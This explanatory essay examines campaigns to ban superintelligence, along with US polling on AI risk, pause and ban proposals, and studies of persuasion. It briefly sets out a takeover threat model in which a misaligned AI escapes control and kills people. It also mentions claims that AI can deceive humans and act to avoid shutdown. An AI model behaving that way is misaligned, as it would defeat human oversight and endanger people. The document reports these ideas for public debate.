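# Can the public be persuaded that advanced AI is too dangerous to build? The evidence, the videos and the critics

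## What is the public being asked to accept?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some of the companies' staff have warned that it could escape human control and kill everyone. Some of them want governments to ban building it.

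Definitions of superintelligence vary, which matters to anyone writing a law or a poll question. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised two of the best-known public appeals, describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release for the same statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a lower bar, "most cognitive tasks". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by the campaigners Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes the danger in the definition, so that superintelligence means any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Hardly anyone would want that built, but a person who hears the institute's wording may picture a brilliant doctor and could well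 give a different answer about a ban.

People who expect superintelligence to be lethal reason roughly as follows. An AI's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, not from instructions that engineers write line by line. Nobody can yet read a system's goals from those numbers or write a chosen goal into them, so the finished system may pursue something its makers never intended. If it is also far more capable than they are, it could take control. It might then kill people to stop them from building a rival, or simply as a side effect of pursuing its goals. Most engineers learn from their failures, but the first serious failure of such a system might leave no survivors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version of this reasoning.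 It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Soares leads.

### The public calls, 2023 to 2025

The first of the big appeals was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Developers and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules. Beyond the pause, the letter asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, independent audits, and liability for harm. The institute stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking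 laboratories to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale.

The letter's call for a pause gathered 31,810 signatures, but Silicon Valley did not heed it, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted two and a half years later.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the text of that letter, though its signatories did ask whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Extinction became the focus on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists,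 and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The sentence proposes no policy, which is presumably part of why three men in charge of building the technology could sign it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, argues that human beings will die out if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". That is a much stronger claim than the 2023 sentence, whose signatories agreed only that the risk deserves attention. A reviewer for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the book's thesis unproven.

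The book asks the major governments for a treaty. Its illustrative draft, presented as the work of amateurs in international law and full of guessed numbers, would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the single steps of arithmetic used to measure how much computing goes into a model). States would report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, a counterpart to the body that inspects nuclear sites. Anyone who owned chips equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict some research. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, says that military force may be necessary against countries that pressed ahead regardless, and accepts that this could mean war.

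*Can a technology really be stopped?* argues that ordinary people would notice very little: today's chatbots could stay, and ChatGPT "wouldn't change quite so often". This understates the change. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement estimates that GPT-4 took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, over ten times the ceiling. Without a special exemption, no company could train another model on the scale of one that the public first used in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares want the limit set far below GPT-4's level for decades, whereas the signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted a temporary stop above that level. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, they concede that preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely", since nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies.

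Five weeks after the book, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

More than 700 people had signed the statement at its launch, according to *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Later totals are far higher but vary by page. The statement's own page has shown 71,390 names, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters has shown 134,015.

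The mixture of names drew more attention than the number. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported for the Associated Press that the Duke and Duchess of Sussex had joined computer scientists, evangelical leaders and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Other signatories included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The White House seemed less sympathetic. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* recalled that David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before. (Transformer disclosed that its publisher takes money from the institute.) Sam Altman, the head of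 OpenAI, had signed the extinction sentence in 2023, but Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted that he had not signed this one. An AI company can agree that a risk deserves priority without changing much, but a prohibition would stop it from building its product.

### From a permanent ban to a duty to disclose

The demands in these appeals differ, and reports about them often use "ban", "pause" and "regulation" loosely. The demands fall into five kinds, listed here from strongest to weakest.

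A permanent ban would outlaw superintelligence for good, whatever scientists later learned about controlling it. None of the campaigns above wants this. Yudkowsky and Soares answer no to the question *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* and add that it shouldn't. They hope it would last long enough for biotechnology to produce much cleverer human researchers, who could then solve the problem of controlling superintelligence. Some of the public does support a permanent ban. In the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 30% of American adults said that superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% said it should be developed only once someone had shown it to be safe.

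A conditional ban lasts until stated conditions are met. The Statement on Superintelligence and the book both call for one, as does the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, under which the United States and China would lead a halt lasting "potentially decades". In 2026, legislators in London and Washington took up bills proposing such bans.

How severe a conditional ban is depends almost entirely on its conditions. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook and a signatory of the 2025 statement, insisted in the launch release that it merely required adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He has a point if a careful developer could meet the conditions in a few years, but if nobody can meet them, the prohibition never ends. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or whether the public has bought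 in, or how either would be measured. Russell and Yudkowsky can therefore both favour a prohibition "until it is safe" while expecting very different futures.

A pause is a temporary halt, such as the one of at least six months proposed in the March 2023 letter. Work resumes when a pause runs out unless someone extends it, whereas a conditional ban stays in force until someone makes the case for lifting it. Most campaigners for a pause want it to be international. In *Building the Pause Button*, the campaign group PauseAI argues that no single country will manage a pause alone, because a country that slows down bears the disadvantages itself while everyone shares the benefits. Signatories of Team Human's 2026 pledge, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, ask for something a little weaker, a "global slowdown through international agreements".

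Mandatory standards let development continue under legally required safety and security measures. In September 2026, Singapore's prime minister and 21 other leaders backed a statement calling for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Under such rules a regulator could hold back a particular model, but the rules would not aim to prevent superintelligence itself.

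Disclosure is the weakest demand, because a company could comply fully and otherwise carry on as before. Companies would have to tell governments or the public what they are building and what has gone wrong. The same leaders asked for shared reporting of serious safety incidents.

This order ranks the demands by how firmly they would block superintelligence, not by how much other AI they would hold up, and a pause can hold up more of it than a ban. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes this argument in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He would prohibit superintelligence but let AI for defence, science and commerce proceed, and he opposes slowing the whole field because he thinks it would still lead to superintelligence, only later. His proposal sounds far easier to accept than Yudkowsky and Soares's, but it depends on someone being able to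 tell, before training a model, whether it will be superintelligent, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can. A voter who hears both proposals described as "a ban on superintelligence" can't tell that one would leave most of the industry alone and the other would freeze it.

Campaigners do not always choose one demand. In 2026 the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to rein in the laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, in a single sentence that Common Dreams quoted in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. MIRI sketches a route to its agreement that starts with limited transparency between the United States and China and only later sets binding limits on training. But Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything short of an effective treaty shutting AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", a remark The Decoder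 repeated in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes two camps among people who worry about AI, who disagree partly about the public. The incrementalists believe that a moderate message keeps governments, universities and companies listening. MIRI believes that people are tired of hedged language and might rise up if someone put the case to them bluntly. Each camp holds its position sincerely and also thinks its own message is better publicity.

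### Four things that "persuaded" can mean

They cannot both be right about the publicity, but to find out which is wrong, we have to define persuasion. Being persuaded can mean at least four things: believing that the danger is real, ranking it above other concerns (which pollsters call salience), supporting a ban, or acting on that support, for instance by writing to a legislator or changing one's vote.

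Denise, an invented survey respondent, manages a pharmacy in Ohio. An interviewer asks her whether advanced AI could threaten the survival of humanity. She has seen a clip of Hinton on the subject and thought him sensible, and she says yes. Asked what worries her most about the country, she mentions the price of groceries and the closure of the local maternity ward. When the interviewer reads out a list of ten issues, she ranks AI eighth. She would not support a law against building superintelligence. She assumes that China would build it anyway, and she would rather the government tested AI systems properly, as it tests the drugs she sells. She has never signed a petition about AI, and she will vote on health care at the next election.

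Denise passes the first test and fails the other three. Her answers are consistent, and they aren't unusual. A newspaper that printed only her first answer would count her as frightened, and a campaigner for a ban might take her for an ally, though her view of policy is closer to that of the 22 world leaders. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety told reporters that 61% of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future. That figure covers only the first test, so we can't tell from it how many of the 61% were like Denise.

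People can also accept a later one of the four claims without accepting the earlier ones. A translator who fears for her income might sign a petition to ban superintelligence without believing the extinction warning. Scher and colleagues openly seek support from such people, noting that others may support a halt even if they don't fear an AI takeover, and the preamble to the 2025 statement lists economic obsolescence and lost liberties before extinction. Support for a ban may therefore rise for reasons unrelated to the extinction warning, and a poll about the ban alone will not show those reasons.

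Some actions also demand much more of people than others. Signing the Team Human pledge takes about a minute. A person enters a name, email address, country and postcode, and the Center for AI Safety promises to deliver the signature to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Choosing a candidate because of AI means giving up something else the voter wanted from the election, which Denise won't do because she wants her maternity ward back.

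## Does the public want AI development stopped?

Most Americans are worried about AI, and most think it is moving too fast. Whether they say they want it stopped depends heavily on what other options the poll gives them.

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. When asked about the pace of AI development, 64% said "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

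Reporters sometimes treat the answer that AI is developing "too fast" as a call to slow it down. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, wrote for the Epoch Times that 70% of people under 30 think the technology "should be slowed", when 70% of them had chosen "too fast". Many would probably like it slowed, but their answer doesn't show who they think should slow it or what they would give up in return.

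Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March. Eighty percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI, though only 38% were very concerned. Fifty-five percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025.

About a third of American adults seem to take the extinction warning seriously, which is a lot for a claim of that kind but well short of a majority. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI's growth would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%). In a March 2025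 YouGov poll, 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. The 61% that the Center for AI Safety quoted in 2023 came from a looser question about whether AI threatened humanity's future.

All of these are surveys of Americans, and opinion in Britain or China may differ.

### Worry since 2023

Worry about AI has risen over the longer term, though surveys disagree about when the rise began. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a survey from December 2025, found that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. Among voters under 30, the rise was 13 points. But Gallup (2026), which runs a regular survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, most of all among young adults. The two findings could both be right if people came to like the tools more while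 worrying more about where they would lead. One of the surveys may also be inaccurate.

Public support for restrictions dates back to at least 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found broad support for regulating AI in a nationally representative American survey from that year. Support for slowing development and for banning advanced systems was higher among people who perceived more risk and people who trusted the government, and lower among those who trusted AI companies.

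More recent surveys show little change. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey from February and March in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 68% in June and July (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). That three-point rise is within the margin of error, so it does not show whether the incidents of that summer changed opinion.

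### Who is worried?

Democrats worry more than Republicans, but the size of the gap varies between polls. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". In the Quinnipiac poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned, but including those who were somewhat concerned narrows the gap to 89% against 78%. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gap when it asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. Just under half of each party gave one of the two highest ratings.

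The gap between the parties tends to be wide when pollsters ask people to judge the government. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said it had done too little to regulate AI. Donald Trump opposes more regulation, so Republicans who give that answer are criticising their own president. That doesn't explain every wide gap. In YouGov's (2026) poll for the Economist at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. Four months later, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points on a similar question. Republicans may have moved towards Trump's position in between, but two polls by different organisations can't establish that.

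The polls disagree on how attitudes to AI vary with age. Older people were much more worried in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and in the Axios Harris poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Several other surveys found that younger people were more pessimistic.

| Survey | Answer | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
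| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 41% (18–34) | 73% (65 and over) |
| Axios Harris, 2025, in The Daily Beast | Prefer slower development | 74% (Gen Z) | 91% (Boomers) |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned | 78% (born 1997–2008) | 82% (born 1946–1964) |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, in Pointer | AI is developing too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |
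| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026, in The Pulse of NH | AI is bad for society | 65% (under 30) | 53% (40 and over) |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is mostly or very risky for society | 57% (18–25) | 44% (65 and over) |

Part of the AI Policy Institute's age gap comes from young people declining to take a side. A third of its voters under 35 were neutral or unsure, against 15% of those over 65. Leaving those people out shrinks the gap from 32 points to about 25, which is still large. The method may matter too. The institute recruited from online panels that people choose to join, whereas Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers and found almost no difference between the generations. But Eom and colleagues also used an online panel and found the young more worried. The polls' dates don't settle the question either. Young people soured on AI in 2026, which might explain their relative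 calm in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, but the AI Policy Institute found its gap in June 2026. A single poll is therefore not enough to show that the young, or the old, are leading the backlash.

### The polls about stopping

The most striking figure for campaigners comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which published it in September 2026. In its poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported a bill combining a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, as did 63% of Republicans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the bill the week before. Common Dreams reported the result without quoting the question, so its article doesn't show how the poll described the bill. According to the article, the bill covers AI able to surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. A voter who heard that definition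 was giving an opinion on AI that disobeys. The bill also joins two policies, so someone who wanted only the pause had to accept the permanent ban too or reject both.

The Future of Life Institute's survey dates from a year earlier. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reaches its headline figure of 64% by adding the people who said "never" to those who would wait for proof of safety. Bryson Gillette, the firm that did the interviews, gives a fuller account in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks".

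In the summer of 2025, the survey company Verasight asked the public about a simpler proposal, a temporary pause. Its question, printed in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), began by telling respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause.

The AI Policy Institute mostly asked voters to choose between two policies. The mandatory standards option would require safety and security measures for the most advanced models, including guardrails to keep AI from evading human control or being used to make biological weapons. The ban would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Under the "no regulation" option, only users would be responsible for illegal activity.

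YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted AI stopped completely.

| Pollster or sponsor | Sample and date | What people were offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, progressive pollster, in Common Dreams | 1,300+ likely voters, September 2026 | Support or oppose a bill for a temporary pause plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
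| Future of Life Institute, campaigns for a prohibition | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Several positions on superhuman AI, from never developing it to developing it "as quickly as possible" | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable; 16% at the normal commercial pace or faster |
| The same survey | The same | Support or oppose an "immediate pause" until safety is proven | 64% support |
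| Verasight, survey company | 1,509 adults, 30 July to 4 August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause, lasting until regulation is tighter, on building AI that beats people at most tasks | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, favours public oversight of AI | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| The same survey | The same | A ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
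| CBS News, broadcaster | 2,051 adults, 16–18 September 2026 | Views on how AI development should proceed | Very few would stop it completely; the general preference was to slow down |

A campaigner could take 68% from this table and an opponent could take 21%, and both would be quoting a real poll.

### How one voter can give all these answers

A voter could give different answers to different polls without changing her mind. Suppose she likes mandatory standards best, a ban second and an unregulated industry least. When Data for Progress asks her about a bill, she supports it because voting it down would leave things as they are. When the AI Policy Institute asks her to choose between standards and a ban, she picks standards, but when it asks her to choose between a ban and no rules, she picks the ban. When CBS News asks about AI in general, including the kinds that might find new medicines,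 she doesn't want it stopped.

If 63% of voters prefer a ban to no regulation but only 21% prefer a ban to standards, then at least 42%, give or take sampling error, want a ban when the alternative is no regulation but not when it is standards. That is twice the share who prefer a ban to standards. A campaign for a ban can count on these voters as long as Congress offers nothing else.

The institute's questions about data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, show the same thing in a better-controlled comparison, because both questions worded the ban identically. In the first question, voters could ban data centres in their area or allow them with no AI-specific rules. Of every 100 voters, 57 chose the ban, 21 chose to allow them and 22 were unsure. In the second question, the alternative to the ban was a data centre with guardrails on safety, security, transparency and extreme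 risks, and job protections such as retraining for workers. This time, 38 chose the ban, 47 chose the regulated data centre and 15 were unsure.

Support for the ban fell by 19 voters, or a third, and seven fewer people were undecided. Together these changes account for the 26 extra voters who would let the data centre be built. These are net figures, so some individuals may have moved the other way. The ban itself had not changed, but a third of its supporters had backed it to reject a data centre without rules.

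The other 38 turned down a data centre even with every safeguard the pollster proposed. The institute's report says little about them, noting that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. But only 47% of voters chose one when they could also refuse it. The higher figures must come from a third question, in which voters chose between regulated and unregulated data centres without the option to reject both.

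Support for the ban on powerful AI fell further, from 63% to 21%, once standards became available. Someone who favours a ban could fairly object that the institute's standards option includes guardrails against AI evading human control. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to build these, so in their view voters picked something no legislature can deliver. Fewer than 66% might have chosen the standards if the question had described them as unproven. The ban was also very broad, covering every system more powerful than today's. Miotti's narrower proposal, which would prohibit superintelligence and leave most of the industry alone, might do better than 21%. For both reasons, 21% probably underestimates support for banning superintelligence when regulation is also on offer, and 68% probably overestimates it.

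### "Until it is safe"

The same 1,007 voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute agreed, by 82% to 8%, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Taken literally, this is overwhelming support for a conditional ban, which seems to conflict with the 21% figure.

Much of this agreement comes from the condition "until it is safe". Hardly anyone believes that companies should be allowed to build something they can't control, so few people would disagree. Agreeing also commits a person to very little, since a voter who expects engineers to make AI safe soon can accept the condition as readily as Yudkowsky can. The Future of Life Institute's 64% is more informative than the 82% because its respondents could choose between "never" and "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe", and they split almost evenly between the two.

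People may not pay attention to the condition for ending a pause. The pause in Verasight's survey would end when stronger regulations were in place, and Congress could meet that condition by passing a law. The pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey would end when AI was proven safe, which might take decades. That is a far more drastic policy, yet 64% supported it, compared with 67% for Verasight's pause, in surveys two months apart. Perhaps most respondents took both questions to be asking whether to be careful with AI.

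### The pull of yes

Some people agree with whatever an interviewer proposes because they are polite, in a hurry or have no view. Pollsters call this agreement bias, and it inflates support for any single proposal.

Many respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey, who rated several approaches to advanced AI one at a time, supported approaches that seem to conflict. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many wanted rules like those for medicines. Rules like those for software were also more popular than an immediate pause, which 64% supported. At least 37% of the sample must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

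People can have good reasons for backing two rival policies. They may think either would be better than the current situation, or want a pause followed by slow development. Supporting both heavy regulation and no restrictions at all is harder to justify.

Agreement bias probably also affects the AI Policy Institute's agree-or-disagree statements, which drew 82% to 86% agreement. When the same voters said whether they supported or opposed individual proposals for testing and reviewing AI, support ranged from 59% to 71%. The topics differ, so the gap between the two sets of results doesn't measure the bias.

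A forced choice avoids the problem because respondents can't agree with everything. But the pollster decides which two options to offer. When asked to choose between a ban and no regulation, 20% of voters said they were unsure, and some of them presumably wanted a different option.

### Opinions made to order

Many respondents had probably never considered superintelligence before a pollster raised it. In Quinnipiac's survey, 34% said they knew "just some" even about AI in general, and 19% said "hardly anything". People in this position form an opinion on the spot, perhaps from the description they have just read or the word "experts" in the question.

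Opinions formed this way can be inconsistent. In the Fox News survey, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Nine months later, CBS News found that most Americans thought the country must develop AI faster than China, but also that the public generally preferred to slow down. People may hope that China will slow down too, or they may not yet have had to choose between the two goals.

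Even so, unease appears in every survey, whoever asks and however they ask, and the wish for some regulation is almost as steady. Support for particular policies is soft, and a vigorous campaign by either side could move it. Opposition to all development looks like a minority view on every measure, though not always a tiny one. When Eom and colleagues gave people the statement that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits, about 26% agreed and nearly half disagreed. That statement is stronger than "never build superhuman AI", which 30% chose in the Future of Life Institute's survey, though agreement bias may have raised the 26% figure. People can also think it was wrong to create AI without wanting to switch it all off now, which may be why CBS News found so few who wanted that.

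### Who paid for the question

Three of the policy polls come from organisations with a stake in the subject, and each produced a result that helps its pollster's cause. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition, found a majority against building superhuman AI under present conditions. Data for Progress tested a progressive bill and found it popular. The AI Policy Institute found that voters want standards. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* describes the institute's purpose as educating people about the "urgent need for public oversight" to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. The institute also has a sister organisation that lobbies for a policy agenda.

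A sponsor can influence a survey's results through its choice of questions. The Future of Life Institute's survey included a quiz on what AI can already do, and the institute highlighted that 72% of high scorers wanted superhuman AI held back or never built, against 49% of low scorers. But the quiz gave marks for believing that AI can already deceive humans and take action to avoid being shut down. Both claims have laboratory evidence behind them, but they are also part of the case that AI is dangerous, so people who had absorbed that case would score higher and be warier. Respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert leaned the other way, with 46% supporting unrestricted development. Whether knowledge appears to make people more cautious therefore depends on whether it is measured by the quiz or by respondents' own ratings.

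Results from pollsters without a campaign offer some reassurance. Verasight found 67% support for a pause, almost the same as Data for Progress's 68%, and the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac surveys clearly show that people are uneasy. The AI Policy Institute also checked its method in 2023 by paying YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and says the answers matched closely. That supports its sampling, but it can't show that the questions were the right ones, because YouGov asked the same ones.

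### Where AI ranks

Every figure so far comes from people who had just been asked about AI. To measure salience, a pollster has to avoid mentioning the subject, as Gallup does when it asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 24% the economy, 16% immigration and 6% health care, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN’s Data Guru Stunned by Americans’ Shift on the Economy*. AI is not among the answers the article lists.

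That poll result predates the incidents and warnings of 2026, and AI may rank higher now. The question also understates concern, because most people name only one or two problems. Only 6% named health care, yet it decides many people's votes. A low score for AI would show that few people put it first, but it could still matter to many.

Public concern about AI looks much greater when survey questions don't make people choose between priorities. In an AP-NORC poll, eight in ten people rated human control of AI as highly important, but they were about as likely to want the government to protect workers, and they didn't have to choose between the two. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without caring much about it themselves.

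Even voters who care a great deal about AI may struggle to vote on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. More people answered "about the same" for AI regulation (24%) than for any other area.

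The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to building data centres locally rose from 49% to 61% between its spring and summer surveys, while broader views of AI stayed stable. Common Dreams describes the issue as dominating the 2026 election season. In March, Quinnipiac had offered opponents three possible reasons for their view, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The danger of AI itself was not on the list, so the survey doesn't show how many opponents also had that in mind.

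## Do arguments about extinction change minds?

People who read or hear the argument that AI could cause human extinction once tend to become slightly more worried, and many don't change their views at all. Published results range from an average rise of about one percentage point in people's estimates of the risk to a study in which 79% of readers said they had become more concerned. Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers asked and how they measured the change.

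### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a public lecture at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections gathered from colleagues, including that AI trained on human writing may be better able to understand human goals. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Audience members answered the same anonymous poll before and after the event. The poll question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if the companies building it carried on largely unimpeded.

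Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched before-and-after answers for 89 of about 180 attendees. The median risk estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The poll offered seven ranges, and the analysis treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could only move in jumps. It rose 20 points because slightly more than half of the group chose an answer above 60% after the event. Fifty-four of the 89 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

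How far people moved depended on how much they already knew about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The 89th person had heard nothing at all about it.)

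Campaigners will like this pattern, because most of the public are new to the argument. It is also unsurprising, because people who already know the argument learn little from hearing it again. But the top row describes 15 people, and the fall among experts comes from two. People also rated their familiarity after the event, when those Soares had just surprised might have been more willing to admit they knew only a little.

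The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. Kestin and Soares compare the first figure with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Denise, the pharmacy manager who ranks AI eighth among her concerns, would not have attended. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. People who choose to attend such a talk are probably more open to its argument than most, but many of them had already accepted it, so their views had less room to change.

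Another 40 people answered the first poll but have no matching answer to the second. Some may have left early because they were unimpressed. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the mean rise across everyone who took the first poll would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

### What a second group would have shown

The Harvard polls had no comparison group that answered both without hearing Soares in between, so there is no way to tell how much the answers would have changed anyway. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk on the dangers of AI may feel pressure to report a higher risk. This is a demand effect, in which respondents change their answers because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure, but respondents can still guess. Answers can also change because people have had an hour to think about a question they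 were unprepared for the first time.

Suppose 100 people attend a talk about AI and extinction, and their average estimate of the risk rises from 20% to 30%. The organisers announce that the talk raised it by 10 points. Now suppose another 100 people, chosen at random from the same crowd, answer the same two polls but hear a talk about AI in hospitals that doesn't discuss extinction. Their average rises from 20% to 26%. Some had never considered the question before and took it more seriously the second time, while others assumed that anyone who asks twice about extinction must be worried about it. The argument that AI could cause extinction is therefore responsible for only the difference between the two rises, which is four points rather than 10.

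The second group might equally have stayed at 20%, in which case the organisers would have been right. Without it, they can't know.

The same gap affects the tests run by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival. Its first study recruited 500 American and Dutch adults and divided them among ten surveys, each based on one news article or video. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading or watching the item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

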